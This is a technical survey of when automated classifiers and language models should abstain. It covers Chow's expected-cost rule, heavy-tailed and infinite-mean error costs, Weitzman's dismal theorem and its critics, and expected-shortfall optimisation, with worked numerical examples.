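# Abstaining under catastrophic or heavy-tailed error costs: expected cost, expected shortfall and lexical priority

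## Chow's rule for abstaining when errors differ in cost

Classification with the option to abstain is a branch of statistics and machine learning that studies automated systems that may decline to make a decision. The system either commits, acting on its own answer, or abstains, handing the case to a person or a safe default. Older papers use the term "reject option" for this. Early work was on character recognition, and the same theory now applies to medical screening, fraud detection and language models that may reply "I don't know".

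Prostate screening illustrates why a system might abstain. The common blood test measures PSA, a protein whose level rises with cancer but also with non-cancerous conditions, so false alarms and missed cancers are both frequent. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2025) computes an interval of scores within which the system abstains. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets a treatment policy defer to a safe default or an expert when several near-optimal policies choose different treatments for a patient.

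Abstaining can take up a specialist's time, delay a payment or make a user leave without an answer. A system that always abstained would make no errors, but it would be useless. Designers therefore need a rule for when to abstain, and it is hard to write one that handles inputs where an error is very unlikely but would be ruinous.

### Equal error costs

C. K. Chow gave the classic rule in 1970. In Chow's setting, a correct answer costs nothing, every wrong answer costs 1, and every abstention costs a fixed amount d, the abstention cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) states the rule in modern notation as giving the most probable label if its probability exceeds 1 − d and abstaining otherwise. A label's error probability is 1 minus its probability, so this means abstaining when the error probability exceeds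 d. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970), published a few months after Chow's paper, put the rule in terms of error probability and noted that the relative costs of error and rejection determine the threshold.

With two labels and d = 0.2, the system answers "positive" when the probability of a positive exceeds 0.8, answers "negative" when it falls below 0.2, and abstains in between. It gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96. If d reaches one half, the system never has reason to abstain, because the more likely of two labels is wrong at most half the time.

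### Unequal error costs

Chow's paper treated only errors of equal cost, but a missed tumour costs more than a misread postcode. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives the general form of the rule, in which the classifier finds the answer with the lowest expected loss on the input and abstains if that loss exceeds the cost of abstaining. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies the same principle, choosing whatever has the lowest expected cost given the input, to classification without abstention.

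Let p(x) be the probability that the system's answer on input x is wrong, and let C be the error cost, the loss from a wrong answer. C may depend on the input and may also be random, since the same dosing mistake can harm one patient badly and another hardly at all. E[C|x] is the average of C over errors on input x.

1. If the system commits, it loses nothing with probability 1 − p(x) and loses C with probability p(x). Its expected loss is p(x) · E[C|x].
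2. If the system abstains, it loses d in either case.
3. Abstaining is therefore the cheaper choice when p(x) · E[C|x] > d.
4. Dividing by the expected error cost gives p(x) > d / E[C|x].

The system abstains on an input when the error probability exceeds the abstention threshold, d / E[C|x]. Setting every error cost to 1 gives Chow's original rule. Expected losses add up across inputs, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss on each input also minimizes the expected total. This assumes that one abstention does not raise the cost of the next, which would be false in a clinic with a fixed number of specialist appointments.

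Banks use the same formula with costs in euros. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) assumes that letting a fraudulent transfer through costs the amount transferred, while investigating any transfer costs a fixed sum. The bank should then investigate when the probability of fraud exceeds the fixed sum divided by the amount. In their example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and an investigation costs €10. Letting the transfer through loses €100 on average, so the bank should investigate even though the transfer is probably legitimate. The threshold is 1% for that transfer, but it would be 10% for a €100 transfer and 0.01% for a €100,000 one. Höppner and colleagues call investigating "predicting fraud", but it amounts to abstaining, because the bank contacts the cardholder at the same cost whether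 or not the transfer is fraudulent.

The expected-cost rule therefore becomes more cautious in exact proportion to the stakes. If the expected cost of an error rises a hundredfold, the error probability that the rule tolerates falls to a hundredth. Someone who asks only that a system be more careful when a life depends on the answer is asking for what the rule already does.

### Language models and stated penalties

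This point is easy to miss in tests of language models, because many models fall short of the rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, with 1 point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) points out that this scoring rule is Chow's loss on another scale, with an abstention cost of 1 − t.

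Models respond poorly to such instructions. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers told 11 frontier models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points on mathematics, medical and science questions. The models almost never abstained at any of these penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering in its tests too, but it also reports a partial remedy. Scores on a hard exam improved when the experimenters themselves applied the optimal threshold to a model's stated confidence.

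A high abstention rate does not show that a model is following the threshold t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models and found that adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so these models were responding to the wording rather than the stakes.

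*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a separate error cost L to each of 15,000 questions, awards 1 point for a correct answer and deducts 2 for refusing a question that has an answer. It derives the best policy, which is equivalent to refusing when the probability of error exceeds 3/(1 + L). This is the threshold d / E[C|x], because a refusal scores 3 points less than a correct answer and an error scores 1 + L less. Of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest utility score while answering 62% of the answerable questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% correctly but scored lower, because it lost more where L was high than it gained where L was low. The comparison is somewhat hard to interpret, since half the questions call for a refusal whatever the error cost, and language models acting as judges supplied the costs.

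All of this is evidence that systems abstain badly by the standard of expected cost, and the remedy is to apply Chow's rule, if necessary from outside the model. It is harder to say whether anything justifies going further and having a system abstain on rare high-stakes inputs even where p(x) · E[C|x] is below d.

### A running example

Suppose a system handles 10,000 requests, with an abstention cost of 1. The system is far more reliable on 100 rare requests than on the routine ones that make up the rest, but an error on a rare request does 100 times as much damage.

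| | Routine requests | Rare requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,900 | 100 |
| Error probability | 2% | 0.05% |
| Error cost | 10 | 1,000 |
| Abstention threshold | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss per request if the system commits | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Loss per request if it abstains | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss for the whole group if it commits | 1,980 | 50 |
| Loss for the whole group if it abstains | 9,900 | 100 |

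Both error probabilities are below their thresholds, so under the expected-cost rule the system commits on every request, with an expected total loss of 1,980 + 50 = 2,030. If it abstained only on the rare requests, the total would be 1,980 + 100 = 2,080. In the scoring scheme for language models, the routine requests correspond to t = 0.9 and the rare ones to t = 0.999, where a wrong answer loses 999 points.

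The decision to commit is closer for the rare requests, whose error probability is half the threshold, than for the routine requests, where it is a fifth. Abstaining on the rare requests would be better only if the cost of an error were above 2,000 or its probability were above 0.1%. If errors occur independently, committing on all hundred leaves a chance of about 4.9% that at least one ends in a loss of 1,000. Abstaining on them would remove that chance but raise the expected total cost by 50. A cautious operator might well prefer to abstain, which raises the question of what principle would justify that choice.

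### Terms for extreme losses

A quantity is heavy-tailed when its extreme values become rarer so slowly that they dominate its average. Their frequency falls as a power of their size, and the tail index, α, is that power. With α = 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times as rare; with α = 1, it is only ten times as rare. The mean is infinite when α is 1 or below. Machine-learning papers often use "long-tailed" for something other than the size of losses. In *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) use it to mean that some classes of input have few training examples, and they show that Chow's rule can perform worse on those classes than on the common ones.

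Two measures from finance describe the bad end of a range of losses, and a list of ten equally likely losses is enough to compute both:

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 10, 40

The mean loss is 6. Value at risk is the loss that outcomes exceed with a chosen small probability. At 20%, it is 4, because two of the ten losses are larger. Expected shortfall is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, called the tail fraction. For the worst 20%, it is (10 + 40)/2 = 25. Many authors call expected shortfall conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and write the tail fraction as 1 − β, so β is 0.8 here. At a tail fraction of 10%, value at risk rises to 10 and expected shortfall to 40.

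If the 40 is replaced with 400, value at risk at the 20% tail fraction stays at 4, because it marks only where the worst 20% of outcomes begins. Expected shortfall rises from 25 to 205, and the mean rises from 6 to 42. Expected shortfall therefore responds to the size of a disaster, as the mean does, but it excludes the eight better outcomes that lower the mean.

Lexical priority gives catastrophe more weight than either measure does. A decision-maker who follows it ranks options by their probability of catastrophe and uses all other costs only to break ties. An option with a 0.009% chance of catastrophe therefore beats one with a 0.010% chance, however much larger its everyday losses are. Some versions let the decision-maker ignore a probability of catastrophe small enough to count as de minimis.

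### Two ways the rule can fail

The formula requires values for the probabilities, the abstention cost and the expected error cost. Höppner and colleagues stress that the probabilities must be calibrated, so that about one in ten cases with a score of 10% is fraudulent. The abstention cost is also a problem because, as Franc and colleagues observe, it may be in different physical units from the cost of an error. The expected error cost is the least reliable of the three when catastrophes are possible. Elkan (2001) points out in a note, *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, that in many domains both costs and probabilities are unknown for new cases and the system must learn to estimate both.

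A variant of the running example shows how unreliable that estimate can be. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 errors on rare requests cost 1 and the remaining one costs a million. The average is still about 1,000, so the correct threshold is still about 0.1%. An analyst with records of 50 past errors has a 95% chance of having seen no disaster, and would then put the error cost at 1 and the threshold at 100%, and never abstain. If the records contain one disaster, the estimated cost is about 20,000 and the threshold 0.005%, so the system abstains on every rare request. A single observation reverses the policy, and both estimates are far from the true average. If the tail index is 1 or below, the average cost is infinite and the formula puts the threshold at zero.

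The other failure arises when the expected cost is finite and everyone agrees on it, but it seems to give too little weight to disaster. Expected cost treats a 0.05% chance of losing 1,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of 0.5. Someone may accept every figure in the table and still deny that equivalence, perhaps because a loss of 1,000 would close the business while a steady run of small losses would not. If closure carries further costs, they belong in C, where the rule can account for them. If the objection remains once C includes everything, it is an objection to averaging itself. In the running example, a decision-maker would have to treat a loss of 1,000 as if it were more than 2,000 to abstain on the rare requests.

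## Disaster losses, Weitzman's dismal theorem and infinite expected cost

Chow's rule works only if the expected error cost is finite and someone can estimate it. Records of several kinds of disaster give reason to doubt both conditions. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, gathered published estimates of the tail index α. Many are below 1, which implies an infinite mean loss.

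| Losses from | Tail index | How many times rarer a loss becomes when it is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | 4 to 5 |
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | 4 to 5 |
| Fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 | 7 |
| Bank operations | 0.7 to 1.2 | 5 to 16 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 | 4 to 32 |

The bank figures come closest to the errors of an automated decision-maker, because operational losses come from failed processes, staff mistakes and broken systems. They are based on more than 40,000 losses in eight lines of business (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024, *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*). The estimated index was below 1 in six of the eight lines, but significantly so in only two. None of the estimates concerns the errors of a classifier or a language model, and many of the decisions these systems make have an obvious maximum loss, such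 as the amount of a bank transfer. The evidence matters for systems whose errors can spread, such as one that controls a power plant or guards a network.

### Estimating a tail index

The classic method, which Bruce Hill published in 1975, uses only the largest losses on record.

1. Take the k largest losses.
2. Take the logarithm of each one and subtract the logarithm of the smallest of the k.
3. Average these differences. One divided by the average is the estimate of α.

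Suppose the five largest losses are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 million. The differences between their natural logarithms and that of the smallest are 2.77, 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0. These average 1.39, so the estimated tail index is the reciprocal, 0.72. If the largest loss were 160 million instead, the average of the five losses would rise from 6.2 million to 35 million, but the estimated index would fall only to 0.54. Taking logarithms reduces the effect of a single extreme loss, which makes the index easier to estimate than the mean.

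Choosing k takes some judgement, because a small k leaves few data and a large one brings in ordinary losses that may not follow a power law. Analysts plot the estimate against k and look for a stretch where it barely moves, usually somewhere between the top 1% and the top 5% of the records. The Alberta wildfire costs have such a stretch, but Chen and Wang warn that some data have none. Another standard method is to choose a high threshold and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed it. Extreme value theory supports using this distribution because no other family can describe such excesses in the limit as the threshold rises.

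Even a good estimate may not show whether the mean is finite. The standard error of Hill's estimate is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of k. With 100 losses in the tail and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.88 to 1.32, so the records are compatible with either a modest mean or an infinite one.

Chen and Wang accept that the world contains a finite amount of money to lose, but they defend models with an infinite mean because these often fit the data better. Any set of records has a finite average, but that average may not settle down as the records grow. With a tail index of 0.65, a hundred times as many records would raise the typical average about twelvefold, because larger samples keep including losses far greater than any before them. An infinite mean describes losses that behave like this over the whole observed range. The description must fail for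 large enough losses, but it may be impossible to tell from the records where. Chen and colleagues add that one can never be certain that real data come from a distribution with an infinite mean.

### How the abstention threshold reacts

Heavy-tailed error costs cause problems even when their mean is finite. Suppose the error cost follows a Pareto distribution with scale 1, so every error costs at least 1 and the probability that it costs more than x is x^(−α). For α above 1, the mean is α/(α − 1). With an abstention cost of 1, as in the running example, the abstention threshold is 1 divided by that mean.

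| Tail index | Mean error cost | Abstention threshold | Data needed to halve the error in a sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 33% | 8 times as much |
| 1.2 | 6 | 17% | 64 times |
| 1.1 | 11 | 9% | 2,048 times |
| 1.05 | 21 | 5% | about 2 million times |
| 1 or below | infinite | 0% | no amount is enough |

When the tail index falls from 1.2 to 1.05, the threshold for abstaining falls from 17% to 5%. The two distributions are hard to tell apart in ordinary records, since 0.4% of errors cost more than 100 at an index of 1.2 and 0.8% do at 1.05.

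The last column follows from how slowly a sample mean converges. When the variance is finite, the typical error of a mean over n records shrinks like n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times the data. When α lies between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the error shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/α)). At α = 1.2 this is n^(−1/6), and halving the error takes 2⁶ = 64 times the data. A hospital with one year of records would need another 63 years at the same rate to halve its error.

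At an index of 1 or below, the threshold is zero, so the system abstains wherever an error is possible, whether its probability is 2% or one in a trillion. Nearly all real inputs could produce an error, so in practice it would abstain on almost everything. This is more caution on rare high-stakes inputs than the running example required, and the system is equally cautious on every other input with the same kind of tail.

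An infinite mean also removes one of the main reasons for minimizing expected cost. Over many decisions, the average loss normally approaches the expected loss, so minimizing the expected loss also keeps the average low. When the mean is infinite, the average does not approach any finite value. Diversifying does not help either. For independent Pareto losses with an index of 1 or below, a tenth share in each of ten losses is more likely to exceed any given amount above the minimum than the whole of one loss. Chen and colleagues start from this result and show that diversifying has a similar disadvantage when the losses are capped, provided the cap is high enough.

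### Expected shortfall and value at risk

Replacing the mean with expected shortfall cannot help here. VaR(u) is the loss that outcomes exceed with probability 1 − u, and β is the point at which the tail begins.

1. The mean loss is the integral of VaR(u) from 0 to 1. The part from 0 to β is at most β · VaR(β), which is finite, so if the mean is infinite, the part from β to 1 must be infinite.
2. Expected shortfall is the part from β to 1 divided by 1 − β, so it is infinite too.

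The proof holds for any tail fraction, so the answer is infinite whether the analyst uses a tail of 0.1%, 5% or 50%.

Value at risk is always finite because it depends only on where the tail begins, not on how bad the worst cases are. For a Pareto cost with scale 1 and index 0.65, it is about 100 at a tail fraction of 5%. But it can miss the danger of committing entirely. On the rare requests in the running example, the error probability is 0.05%, well below 5%, so the value at risk of committing is zero however much an error costs. A rule based on value at risk would therefore commit on exactly the inputs that worry a cautious operator. Chen and Wang still list it among the few measures that are usable when the mean is infinite, along with a variant that averages over a range of bad outcomes but excludes the very worst.

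### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, derived a heavy tail from a lack of loss records, whereas the heavy tails above came from such records. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, wanted to know how much people should give up now to avert a climate catastrophe. The paper, published in a journal in 2009, contains what he called the dismal theorem, which he argued for in five steps.

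1. Set present consumption at 1, and let c be consumption about two centuries from now, after any damage from climate change. An extra unit is worth more when people are poor. In the simplest version its value, the marginal utility, is c^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.
2. Let y be the logarithm of c, which varies around a known average with a spread of s. If y is normal and the analyst knows s, expected marginal utility is finite.
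3. The analyst does not know s, and has only n past observations and a prior belief that gives a spread of s a weight proportional to s^(−k). Bayes' rule combines the two.
4. To predict y, the analyst averages over every value of s that is still possible. Large values become unlikely as data accumulate, but they never disappear, and they fatten the tails of the prediction. The probability density of a very low y falls only as a power of its size, with an exponent of n + k.
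5. Marginal utility is e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so expected marginal utility is infinite for every finite n.

If n + k = 10 and η = 2, the density falls by a factor of about 1,000 between y = −10 and y = −20, while marginal utility rises by a factor of about 485 million. With more observations, marginal utility would start to rise faster than the density falls only further out in the tail, but it would always do so eventually.

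The same steps apply to error costs. An analyst might assume that the logarithm of the error cost is normal, which gives a finite mean if the variance is known. If the variance is unknown and the analyst uses Weitzman's prior, the predicted cost has an infinite mean however many errors are on record. The abstention threshold is then zero, so uncertainty about the variance becomes a reason to abstain everywhere.

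The dismal theorem stays within expected utility theory. Weitzman suggests that, where a catastrophe has no clear upper limit, a separate principle of aversion to unknown probabilities may be unnecessary, because averaging over them already produces a strong aversion. This counts against supplementing the expected-cost rule for abstention. Someone uneasy about a rare high-stakes input because nobody knows how bad an error could be can include that uncertainty in the error cost C, but the rule then has no stable answer.

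Weitzman repairs the calculation by putting a floor, D, under consumption. At y = −10, people would be living on about 1/22,000 of what they have today, which nobody could survive, so the floor must be higher than that. Weitzman sets it by analogy with the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. The corresponding number for a society, λ, is the rate at which it would trade consumption for a lower probability of its own destruction. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption. Estimates for individual lives suggest a λ of about 100, which puts the floor at roughly 1%. A λ of 1,000, which might be more realistic for a civilization, puts it at 0.1%.

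Expected marginal utility is now finite, but it grows without limit as λ does, and Weitzman states the theorem in this form. In one of the paper's examples, a catastrophe that ends all life has a probability of 0.5% and λ is 1,000, so people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid it. The same formula gives 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if it is 10,000. The recommendation depends mostly on λ, which Weitzman admits nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

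### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's reply

William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of distribution matters, but argued that the theorem's conditions hold only in limited cases. One condition is that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), Nordhaus shows how odd this is by imagining that an asteroid might hit the Earth and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under this condition, society should pay the $10 trillion however small the probability of impact, even if it is 10 to the power of minus one million. No society behaves like this, and Nordhaus concludes that near-zero consumption must be extremely bad but not infinitely so.

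An abstaining system with an unlimited error cost would likewise incur the abstention cost on every request to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of error. The asteroid example is a good argument against taking an infinite expected cost literally, but it doesn't show which finite number to use.

Nordhaus also tried to measure the tail. In a simplified version of the theorem, consumption has a Pareto tail as it falls towards zero, and expected marginal utility is infinite only if η is at least 1 plus the Pareto exponent. Nordhaus examined falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was about 4.2 for all falls above a modest size and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Even with the lower exponent, η would have to be at least about 3.4 for the expectation to be infinite, which is more risk aversion than economists usually find. Nordhaus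 therefore concluded that there was so far no evidence of a tail heavy enough to make the expectation infinite.

This test is weaker than it looks because it extrapolates from wars and collapses that countries survived, whereas Weitzman was concerned with unprecedented events. The test also favours Nordhaus because he uses a power law for consumption, which has a much thinner tail than the power law Weitzman derived for the logarithm of consumption. Nordhaus acknowledges that the choice of variable is an important assumption.

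Weitzman had answered the original critique within months in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), where he conceded that there are many easy ways to remove the infinity, such as cutting off the distribution or limiting disutility. The result is then a very large finite number that depends on how the analyst cut off the tail. Nordhaus's own models use the type of utility function that the asteroid example discredits, and Weitzman took the criticism of that function as further proof that results in this field depend on arbitrary choices.

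Weitzman recommended that economists keep using cost-benefit analysis but try many different assumptions about the extremes, respect any conclusion that holds under all of them, and tell policymakers when none does. He thought most cost-benefit analyses would pass this test, because most projects can damage only a small part of what people have. Likewise, where contracts, physical limits or the size of a transaction cap the damage from an error in an automated decision, the dismal theorem gives no reason to depart from an ordinary estimate of expected cost.

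### Millner's analysis

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted criticisms of the dismal theorem into three kinds, about policy, fat tails and the utility function, and found only the last kind convincing.

The policy criticism is that infinite marginal utility applies only to the first tiny unit that people set aside for the future. Once they have set aside a reasonable amount, a further unit has finite value, so an optimal policy exists. Millner replies that this holds only if people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. Real climate policy changes the probabilities of outcomes, and catastrophe may remain possible under every policy. The criticism applies even less to abstention, because a system either commits or abstains, so the comparison is between the total expected costs of the two options. If committing has an infinite expected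 cost and abstaining has a finite one, abstaining minimizes expected cost.

Millner traces the fat tail in Weitzman's result to the prior. The prior weight s^(−k) is a power law, so the prediction has a heavy tail too. The principle of maximum entropy, another respectable way to represent ignorance, gives an exponential prior, which according to Millner leads to a thin tail. The planet also cannot warm without limit in a finite time. But even with a limit on warming, consumption might reach zero at some high but attainable temperature. In that case, any positive probability of reaching that temperature, however small, makes expected welfare minus infinity, provided η is at least 1 at very low consumption.

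The remaining option is to change the utility function. Millner proposes one in which risk aversion fades as consumption approaches zero, so that total ruin has a finite disutility. The value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is then finite even under a very heavy-tailed distribution, but it varies by a factor of about 10⁸ as one parameter of the function goes from 0.001 to 1, and changes little above 1. Millner regards this as solving the technical problem but not the ethical one, since someone still has to decide how bad the end of civilization is. Combining people's preferences may not settle that. Millner gives an example in which every individual has a finite limit to disutility but society does not, because the few most risk-averse people dominate the total.

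Millner also relies on Graciela Chichilnisky's theorem that, when utility is bounded, sufficiently improbable events cannot reverse the ranking of two options. How improbable they must be depends on the bound. On a rare request in the running example, committing has an expected cost of 0.5 and abstaining costs 1. If no error can cost more than a million, an event needs a probability of at least 0.5 in a million to close that gap, and the operator can ignore anything less likely. If the maximum is a billion, the threshold falls to 0.5 in a billion.

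### Testing for an infinite mean

Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, addressed the dispute statistically, using the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If the dismal theorem holds, the distribution of this cost should have a tail index below 1. They ran three economic models of climate change 100,000 times each, with randomly drawn inputs, and estimated the tail index of the results.

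With moderate settings for discounting and risk aversion, Hill's estimator gave a tail index of about 9 for the DICE model, 3.5 for PAGE and 0.6 for FUND. The mean is therefore finite in the first two models and infinite in the third. At a higher discount rate, FUND's index rises to about 3.5 and its mean becomes finite, because discounting shrinks the distant damages where most of the uncertainty lies.

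The thin tails are less reassuring than they seem. PAGE draws its inputs from triangular distributions, which have fixed upper and lower limits, so the modellers had excluded the most extreme cases before the test began. DICE and FUND also differ in how damage reduces welfare. The test results largely reflect assumptions built into the models, and an operator who simulates an automated system's errors would face the same problem.

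Anthoff and Tol also analysed 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 148 papers. Hill's estimator gave an index between 1.08 and 1.23, depending on how they weighted the papers, with standard errors of 0.34 or more, so they could not exclude an infinite mean. The journal version, *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2022), calls this "qualified support" for the theorem. They advise testing a model's output in this way before using its average, and not using the average if the test suggests that it does not exist. The same precaution would make sense before computing an abstention threshold, although an index near 1 will often leave it unclear whether the mean is finite.

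### What a cap does to the threshold

An operator who needs a decision today will probably cap the error cost. Suppose that error costs for both kinds of request in the running example follow a Pareto distribution with scale 1 and index 0.65, in the middle of the range for cyber losses, instead of being fixed at 10 and 1,000. If any loss above a cap K is counted as K, the mean cost is 1 + (K^0.35 − 1)/0.35.

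| Cap on the error cost | Mean error cost | Abstention threshold | Routine requests (2% errors) | Rare requests (0.05% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 30 | 3.3% | commit | commit |
| A million | 358 | 0.28% | abstain | commit |
| A billion | 4,034 | 0.025% | abstain | abstain |

The system and its errors are the same in all three rows, but the resulting policy is different in each. The system should abstain on the rare requests if the cap is above about 135 million and commit if it is below, so anyone who sets the cap can get whichever decision they want.

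Records are little help in making this choice. Only about one error in 7,900 costs more than a million, and the rare requests produce an average of 0.05 errors in each batch of 10,000 requests, so an operator would have to process about 159,000 batches before expecting to see one such loss on a rare request. Chen and colleagues note that, in general, when analysts cut off a heavy tail or replace its far end with a lighter one, the results vary greatly with the method.

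The cap sometimes has a principled basis. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so one that considers only its own losses would set the cap at the value of its assets. The people its system harms may lose far more, so a regulator acting for them would set a higher cap and want the system to abstain more often. The company and the regulator then disagree about whose losses to include in C, which is easier to resolve than how much weight to give extreme outcomes in general. Where neither law nor physics sets a limit, the cap is a judgement about how bad the worst case is, and it should be as open to challenge as any other value judgement.

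### When abstaining can also end in disaster

All of this assumes that abstaining has a fixed cost. But a person who takes over a case can also make a catastrophic mistake, and the default may itself be dangerous. An automated system does not remove the danger by handing back control of a reactor or declining to authorize an emergency shutdown. Weitzman raised the same problem for climate policy, asking how to compare the fat tail of warming with the fat tails of remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. Millner shows that the problem can arise in a standard model, where under plausible assumptions expected welfare is minus infinity at every level of spending on emission cuts.

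If both options have heavy-tailed losses with a tail index of 1 or below, both have an infinite expected cost. The difference between the two costs is then undefined, so Chow's rule cannot choose between the options, even if one is a thousand times more likely to end in disaster.

Capping the cost of an error makes the comparison possible again, but the answer differs from the case where abstaining was safe. Suppose the system errs on 0.05% of rare requests and the person who takes over errs on 0.04%, with the same distribution of costs, and that each handover still costs 1. Abstaining then removes only a fifth of the risk. With a cap of a billion, that saves about 0.4 on average, less than the cost of the handover, so the system should commit, whereas it should abstain if the handover were safe. Abstaining becomes worthwhile only if the cap exceeds 13 billion.

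Chen and Wang adapt a method from the theory of economic growth to suggest a way of comparing two infinite expectations without a cap. The method lines up the two distributions from their best outcomes to their worst, subtracts one loss from the other at each point, and adds up the differences. In many cases the sum has a definite sign even though neither expectation is finite. With error probabilities of 0.05% and 0.04%, the differences at the bad end add up to infinity and the method favours abstaining. It would still do so if the probabilities were 0.05% and 0.0499%, even if each handover cost 1,000 instead of 1. Ordinary costs affect the result only when the two tails are identical, so for losses of this kind the method amounts to lexical priority for avoiding catastrophe.

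If the tail indices differ, even the probability of disaster no longer affects the decision. With an index of 0.65 for committing and 0.70 for abstaining, the method favours abstaining even if the person who takes over makes errors ten times as often as the system. An estimate of 0.65 from a hundred extreme losses has a standard error of about 0.065, which is larger than the 0.05 difference that determines the decision.

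## Expected shortfall applied to single decisions

Expected shortfall is infinite whenever the expected error cost is, so it can help only when the expected cost is finite. In those cases, it is the most common way to give bad outcomes more weight than expected cost does. An operator who adopts it must still decide which outcomes to rank, and the choice changes the rule for abstaining. The operator can pool the outcomes of all 10,000 requests in the running example and average the worst 5%, or average the worst 5% of possible outcomes for each request separately.

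### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Computing expected shortfall from its definition requires finding the value at risk first. This makes it awkward to optimise, because every change of policy can also move the start of the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that gives both measures at once. For a loss L and a tail fraction 1 − β:

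expected shortfall = the minimum over t of t + E[(L − t)₊] / (1 − β)

Here (L − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it does not. Raising t by a small amount δ adds δ to the first term and lowers the second by δ · P(L > t)/(1 − β), because the excess of every outcome above t shrinks by δ. The sum therefore falls as long as P(L > t) is greater than 1 − β. It reaches its minimum when t is the value at risk, and that minimum equals the average loss in the tail.

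The earlier list of ten losses (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 10, 40) shows this at a tail fraction of 20%.

| t | Average excess over t | Excess divided by 0.2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 24 | 26 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 21 | 25 |
| 10 | 3 | 15 | 25 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 30 |

The minimum is 25, as before, and any t from 4 to 10 attains it.

The formula makes optimisation easier because an analyst can search over policies and values of t together, without computing the value at risk for each policy. If the loss is convex in the decision, the joint problem is convex too, so any local minimum is global. If the loss is linear in the decision and the analyst uses a sample of scenarios, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even when it is large. Value at risk is harder to minimise because, when computed from scenarios, it can have many local minima.

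Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed that losses vary continuously. Their follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete losses, such as the 0, 1, 10 and 1,000 in the running example.

Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, turned the formula into a machine-learning training method. They replace the loss ℓ on each training example with t + (ℓ − t)₊/(1 − β) and use ordinary gradient descent to adjust t along with the model. For convex losses, the gap between the trained model and the best possible one shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), where n is the number of examples. The guarantee requires losses between 0 and 1, so it does not cover unbounded error costs. It also weakens as the tail gets smaller, so a tail fraction of 5% needs at least 25 times as many examples as one of 25% for the same guarantee.

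### Pooling the outcomes of all requests

Let L be the loss on a random request the system handles, and suppose the operator wants the policy with the lowest expected shortfall of L. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2023) notes that choosing the action with the lowest expected cost for each input also gives the policy with the lowest expected cost overall. The same approach doesn't work for expected shortfall, because whether a loss falls in the worst 5% depends on the losses on all the other requests.

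For a fixed t, the quantity to minimise is an ordinary average over inputs, so the best action can again be chosen separately for each input. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) use this to train and apply classifiers, and point out that only the shared value of t links one input to another.

The results for abstention below follow from the formula by direct calculation and are not quoted from a published paper. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, abstaining costs d, and every error costs at least d.

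1. Only values of t between 0 and d matter. No loss is negative, so raising a negative t to zero lowers the sum. At t = d, abstaining everywhere gives a sum of d, and a larger t gives a sum of at least t.
2. For t in this range, abstaining exceeds t by d − t. Committing exceeds it only if the answer is wrong, by p(x)(E[C|x] − t) on average.
3. Each input therefore contributes the smaller of d − t and p(x)(E[C|x] − t).
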